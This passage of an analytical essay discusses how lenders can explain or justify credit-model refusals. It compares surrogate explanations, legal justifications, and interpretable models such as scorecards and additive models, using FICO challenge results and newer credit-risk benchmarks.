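Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case. One is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start it, and different choices produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. The 30 are wrong if refusal is warranted, and the 70 are wrong if approval is, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

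The figure shows that the outcome of the lender's procedure depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a human to look at her case again but may not be enough to reverse the decision. It doesn't mean that there is at least a 30 per cent chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusal is the warranted decision, the model that refused her was right, whatever the others would have done. Even if all 100 models had refused her, that wouldn't prove the refusal right, since they all learned from the same past borrowers.

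Another kind of evidence is a mistake in her record. The lender may have an old employment status, a debt entered twice, or a court judgment against someone with the same name. If she can prove the mistake, and the model approves her once the record is corrected, the lender has no ground for refusing her unless it doubts its own model. To find out, she needs to see the data the lender used and have the corrected record run through the model. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest giving applicants a limited number of such queries. A surrogate is a poor substitute for the model here, since its answer might change when the model's doesn't.

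The third kind is information that the model never used. In world A, half of the 200 delinquent applicants still have their jobs, and only a tenth of those default, which is within the lender's limit of 15 per cent. If these 100 send in payslips and the lender approves them, 90 will repay and 10 will default. The lender's wrong decisions then fall from 236 to 156. It refuses 50 people who would have repaid, down from 140, and lends to 106 who default, up from 96.

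According to the paper's theorem, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but this is guaranteed only if the cut-off is 50 per cent. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 15 per cent, and 1,000 applicants all appear to have a 14 per cent risk. The lender approves them all, and 140 default. New evidence then shows that half have a risk of 16 per cent and half of 12 per cent. The lender now refuses 500 people, of whom 420 would have repaid, and lends to 60 who default, which makes 480 wrong decisions. More evidence does never increase the expected cost of the errors, if each is weighted as the cut-off implies. A 15 per cent cut-off treats a bad loan as about 5.7 times as costly as a lost good customer, so the lender's losses fall slightly, from the equivalent of 793 lost customers to 760. Lenders therefore have a reason to welcome new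 evidence, but applicants as a group don't always benefit from it.

Payslips have to come from the applicant, and the lender may have no model that includes them. She then has to persuade someone, usually by negotiating, that the new information changes her chance of repaying. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account works best when both sides want the right answer. When the two sides don't, they leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate.

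They also argue that European applicants may already have rights to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a view supports letting applicants submit new facts. The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, call for lenders to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment offers some support for answering what-if questions, since it treats the effect of different data as useful information. The claim that lenders must reveal how often other models would have disagreed has the least basis in the legal text. Such disclosure would also be expensive, because a lender would have to train and check many models it never intended to use.

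### Explanation or justification?

Górski's objection to technical explanations is instead that applicants can't use them even when they are accurate. Lawyers shown the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP didn't know how to interpret it, and surveys suggest that banks use these methods mainly to help their own developers. A lender can therefore formally comply by sending an applicant a list of weights she can't understand.

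Górski thinks the applicant needs a justification that sets out the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument leading from them to the refusal. He compares the lender to a judge. A judge has to give reasons that others can examine, but isn't expected to report which neurons fired or how mood affected the case. A judge who relies on an expert also can't simply reply that the expert decided, and a bank shouldn't be able to say that about a credit score. Under European data protection guidelines, lenders should similarly explain why the categories of data they used are relevant.

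A justification can use repayment records to show why delinquency should count against anyone, which a surrogate can't do. But a justification can be sound and still have nothing to do with the decision. The lender with the late-fee model could write a persuasive letter about the applicant's delinquency, citing good evidence that delinquent people default more often. If the applicant then proved that the delinquency was a clerical error, a judge who had relied on it would have to reconsider, but the black box would refuse her again because of the late fee. Górski suggests that language models could draft the letters, supported by explanation methods and a layer of logical rules. This would make fluent letters easy to produce, whether or not they match the credit model.

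An accurate explanation of the model's decision is useful even though it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. An applicant who learns that the decision was based on a missed payment can check whether she missed it. If she missed it only because of a fault in her bank's payment system, she knows to send the lender the bank's letter about the fault. If a surrogate's explanation wrongly gives her income as the reason, she will send her payslips instead, and the missed payment will stay on her record.

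## Would an interpretable credit model make the surrogate unnecessary?

If a lender's own model is a short scorecard, it doesn't need a surrogate, because the card shows how many points an applicant lost for a missed payment and the lender can tell her. Rudin wants institutions to use interpretable models like this one so that they don't have to explain black boxes. For certain high-stakes decisions, she suggests a rule against deploying a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would allow the black box but require its owner to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

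Her main reason is that complex models often perform little differently from much simpler ones when the data are a well-prepared table of meaningful features, such as income and missed payments. She argues that many different models will fit a limited number of records about equally well, and if there are enough of these models, some are probably simple. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular lender will find one.

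Simple models also make faults in the data easier to see. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and starting again. If a clerk had swapped the labels on good and bad loans, a lender would notice that its scorecard rewarded missed payments. A surrogate might reveal this too, but the analyst would have to troubleshoot two models, because the fault could be in either one.

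A scorecard also shows a loan officer what it leaves out. If an applicant mentions that she has just lost her job, the officer can see that employment isn't on the card and allow for it separately. With a black box, the officer can't tell how much of that risk the score already reflects.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO released data on home-equity loans for a competition to explain credit models. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's group entered an interpretable model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on these data.

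The winning entry was an additive model, which has this general form:

log odds of default = constant + f₁(missed payments) + f₂(card balances) + …

Each f can be a curve, so a reader can plot each feature's effect separately. A scorecard is a simple case. The group's version sorted related features into subgroups, scored the applicant on each subgroup and combined the scores.

In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (2023), Davis, Lo and colleagues, one of whom works for FICO, tested this model against others on the same data. Of the 10,459 borrowers, 5,459 fell at least 90 days behind within two years. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. AUC again measures how well a model ranks bad borrowers above good ones.

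| Model | Interpretable? | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, weight-of-evidence features | No | 74.75% | 0.814 |
| Additive model from Rudin's group | Yes | 74.12% | 0.810 |
| Neural network, one-hot features | No | 74.10% | 0.806 |
| Random forest | No | 73.77% | 0.798 |
| Small optimal tree | Yes | 72.28% | 0.742 |
| One rule | Yes | 70.71% | 0.706 |

The two networks differ in how the researchers prepared the features. One-hot encoding gives each category its own yes-or-no column. Weight of evidence, a standard method for scorecards, replaces each value with a number:

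weight of evidence = log (share of all good borrowers in this band ÷ share of all bad borrowers in this band)

If 60 per cent of good borrowers and 30 per cent of bad ones have no missed payments, that band gets a value of log 2, or about 0.69.

Davis and colleagues conclude that the neural network outperforms every other model. Its accuracy is 0.63 percentage points higher than the additive model's, a difference of about six borrowers in 1,000, but each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Changing how the features were prepared affected the network's accuracy slightly more than replacing the network with the additive model did. These results support Rudin's claim better than they support the paper's conclusion, although the small tree and the single rule did lose accuracy.

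For 1,000 borrowers in the same proportions as the dataset, the error rates imply that the network would refuse roughly 135 good borrowers and accept 117 bad ones, while the additive model would refuse 145 and accept 114. The network would therefore accept ten more good borrowers and three more bad ones than the additive model, which is worthwhile only if a bad loan costs less than about 2.8 times the profit on a good one. These figures use a cut-off of 50 per cent. A cautious lender would set a lower one, and either model might then be the better choice.

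The dataset also makes the task unusually easy for simple models, because one of its 23 features is a credit score. The single rule in the table classifies anyone with a score below 72 as a bad risk. A model that relies on this feature is only partly interpretable, because the data don't show how the score was calculated.

In a Bank of Spain case study, *Unwrapping Black-Box Models*, Tejero (2022) used far more data, training a neural network on 3.18 million mortgages with 19 features of the loans and borrowers. Only 0.61 per cent of the mortgages defaulted within the year, and the network's AUC was 0.90. The study compared explanation methods rather than credit models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a simpler model would have lost.

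### Newer and larger comparisons

The FICO data are a single, rather unusual dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets about default. The table shows the averages for logistic regression, CatBoost (the best of the boosted trees) and TabPFN-3, which had the highest AUC of all. TabPFN-3 is a neural network that its developers trained on artificial tables. It takes a lender's past loans and the new applications as input and makes predictions without further training.

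| | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.715 | 0.750 | 0.764 |
| Share of defaulters flagged | 64.8% | 65.5% | 67.5% |
| Share of flagged people who defaulted | 37.7% | 44.1% | 46.0% |
| Error in predicted default rate (percentage points) | 0.1 too low | 1.3 too high | 1.4 too low |

The three models catch about the same share of defaulters, but logistic regression flags more good borrowers. Of every 100 people it flags, about 62 would have repaid, compared with 56 for CatBoost and 54 for TabPFN-3. If a lender refused everyone flagged, much of the harm from using the simpler model would fall on applicants who would have repaid. However, the researchers chose the cut-offs to balance the two shares in the table, whereas a lender would choose them according to its costs.

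Logistic regression did better in some conditions. When trained on only 750 loans, it scored 0.673, almost level with CatBoost's 0.677. When the researchers removed defaulters until only 0.25 per cent of the remaining borrowers had defaulted, it scored 0.689, slightly ahead of CatBoost's 0.683. TabPFN-3 beat both models in each case, but it underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets. This matters to a bank that uses the predictions to decide how much capital to hold, though a separate calibration step can correct the error.

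The benchmark is less damaging to Rudin's position than it looks, because it included no additive models with curves and no scorecards with banded features. Plain logistic regression gives each numerical feature a straight-line effect, so it can't represent a risk that falls until a borrower has four credit cards and then rises. Baesens and colleagues also compressed datasets with more than 99 features into mixtures of the original features, which would make even a logistic regression hard to read.

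Banding the features doesn't always close the gap. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, used weight of evidence in a logistic regression for Taiwanese credit-card customers. The regression's AUC was 0.056 below that of XGBoost, another kind of boosted trees. The bands may have been too coarse, or default may depend on combinations of features. Kanziga et al. also cite a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which combined models gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC, so the gap doesn't seem to have closed.

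Research on additive models is more encouraging, but much of it isn't about credit. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model from Microsoft, as about as accurate as XGBoost. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also describes additive models as competitive on tabular data, particularly small tables, but says they lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. For example, a purely additive model would fail to reproduce the earlier black box, which refuses people with either a short credit history or a large loan but approves those with both or neither.

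A logical model can handle combinations like these and still give each applicant a short reason. Rudin describes a list of sufficient grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past accounts" or "a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts". Even if the list had hundreds of entries, a refused applicant would need to see only one that applied to her. But if several apply, fixing the one she was shown won't get her the loan. A list that long would also be hard for the lender to check as a whole.

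The evidence therefore supports trying an interpretable model first, but not assuming that it will match the black box. Rudin's stricter rule would be hard to apply to lending, since a regulator would have to decide how small a gap counts as equal performance and whether the lender had seriously tried to build an interpretable model. Under her reporting rule, the regulator would not have to define equal performance. The rule would also show how a well-built additive model compares with a black box on the lender's own applicants, which these benchmarks do not.

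### What lenders use now

Logistic regression still seems to be lenders' normal choice. Kanziga and colleagues write that nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending, and Baesens and colleagues say that only linear models could claim to be the industry standard. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), however, describes combinations of tree ensembles and SHAP as increasingly common in the credit-scoring literature.

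Tejero, who works in banking supervision, reported in 2022 that lenders were showing more interest in complex methods for internal management and for calculating capital requirements. Kanziga and colleagues write that digital lenders in Africa increasingly use machine learning on data such as mobile-phone records because many of their customers have no credit history. These are specialists' descriptions, not counts of lenders, so they don't show what share of credit decisions black-box models now make.

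### Reasons to keep the black box

The best argument for a black box is that better predictions can benefit both lenders and borrowers. Davis and colleagues argue that even a small gain matters in a market as large as American mortgages, and that more accurate models could give more people access to loans. But they don't estimate profits or extra loans. The improvement they have in mind is the network's lead of four percentage points over the single rule, and its lead over the additive model is less than a sixth of that.

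To support their point about access to credit, they cite a paper by Fuster and colleagues, which Baesens and colleagues cite as evidence that machine-learning scorecards are especially vulnerable to bias. Both points could be right, since a more accurate model might approve more people overall but fewer in some groups. The argument is strongest for a lender that has measured a large gap on its own applicants and knows who would gain from it.

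Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to use a black-box model. Rudin accepts that companies selling individual predictions could lose most of their profits if customers could use a simple public formula, and she suggests paying a lump sum for developing one. But a bank can let its staff and regulator read a simple scorecard while keeping it secret from competitors. Secrecy can still be a reason to add complexity, because outsiders can reverse-engineer a simple model more easily.

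Defenders of secrecy also worry that applicants will manipulate a score once they know how it works. Rudin replies that this shouldn't be a problem if the score is well designed, because raising it should mean becoming more creditworthy. That is true only if the features cause repayment. The applicant in world A who cleared her arrears with a relative's money would get a better score without becoming more likely to repay. Rudin says elsewhere in the paper that a purely predictive model doesn't represent causes, so applicants could still manipulate a scorecard built by her methods.

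Many lenders already have a black box, and replacing it takes time and skilled staff. The entry from Rudin's group needed an expert to sort the features into groups, and she concedes that many organisations have nobody with the right training. A surrogate is useful while the old system is still making decisions. But a lender that trained its own black box has the repayment records it needs to train an interpretable model, so these difficulties mainly justify using a surrogate during the transition. The case for a surrogate is stronger for a lender that buys its scores and has few records of its own.

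Surrogates are easiest to defend as internal checks. If a surrogate wrongly suggests that a model depends on an applicant's country of birth, an analyst can query the model and catch the error before it affects anyone. Rudin accepts part of this argument. She describes a neural network that used the word "portable" on hospital X-rays, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition, and says that even an explanation of a black box would have exposed the fault.

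In Tejero's study, LIME and SHAP were generally compatible and gave useful information about the mortgage network. But SHAP gave little importance to the loan's current status, which ranked second under LIME and two other measures. An analyst who used only SHAP could have overlooked it. Tejero advises caution because the likely causes of the discrepancy, such as missing values and features that depend on one another, are common in credit data.

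### Putting the surrogate in charge

If the surrogate predicts repayment almost as well as the black box, the lender can use the surrogate to make the decisions. Its fidelity to the black box then no longer matters to applicants, because its rules are the actual reasons for each decision.

If the invented bank replaced its black box with Tree 2, however, it would approve 12 applicants whom the black box refuses and refuse 42 whom the black box approves. Those 42 include all 30 delinquent applicants the black box approves. The bank can't tell from the 94.6 per cent fidelity whether these changes are improvements. It has to test both models against repayment records. BBVA did this with its mortgage model and found that the copy was about five percentage points less accurate.

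A lender should also test a model of the same kind trained directly on its loan records. TREPAN's decision trees, which were trained to copy a neural network, beat ordinary trees when real cases were scarce. But in Eshbaugh's insurance data, a linear formula trained on real costs beat one trained to copy a neural network. Copying a black box is therefore more likely to be worthwhile for a lender with few past loans.

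Kanziga and colleagues propose keeping the scorecard and adding a correction from boosted trees:

predicted risk = scorecard's risk + weight × correction

The weight is largest when the scorecard is least certain. They measure how interpretable each prediction is by the scorecard's share:

share = scorecard's risk ÷ (scorecard's risk + size of the weighted correction)

On the Taiwanese data, this hybrid matched XGBoost, with an AUC of 0.776. But only 6.3 per cent of its predictions had a share of at least 0.9, the researchers' threshold for a fully interpretable prediction.

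The measure also depends heavily on the applicant's risk. A correction of two percentage points gives a share of 0.94 if the scorecard's risk is 30 per cent, but only 0.71 if it is 5 per cent. The researchers acknowledge this effect. They use SHAP to explain the correction for applicants whose share is below 0.7, so their explanations still rely partly on a post-hoc method.

Those applicants may be unevenly distributed across groups. In a second test, on survey data from four East African countries, predictions fell below 0.7 more often for rural people than for urban people, by 18 percentage points. The gap between people with at most primary education and those with more was 32 points. This test was about predicting who had a bank account, not who defaulted, but a lender using a hybrid could check its own applicants in the same way.

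### A readable model still doesn't show the causes

If the lender in world A fitted a scorecard to all 1,000 repayment records, with no column for job loss, the scorecard would show exactly how the lender decides. Unlike a surrogate, it would be fitted to borrowers' actual repayment outcomes instead of a black box's predictions, and it would give the correct default rates for people with and without arrears. But it would be no better than the black box at showing whether clearing arrears helps people repay.

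*FlagGAM* (2026) presents an interpretable additive model and suggests using it for credit screening. It warns against treating the model's rules as causal without checking them against expert knowledge, because the rules may reflect bias or the data collection method. This warning is easier to forget with an interpretable model, because the reader knows that the rule decided the case.

Like black boxes, equally accurate scorecards can produce different reasons when features are correlated. Rudin considers this an advantage, since an expert can choose the scorecard that makes the most sense. But the reason in a refused applicant's letter may then depend on which scorecard the expert preferred, even though the letter describes that scorecard accurately.
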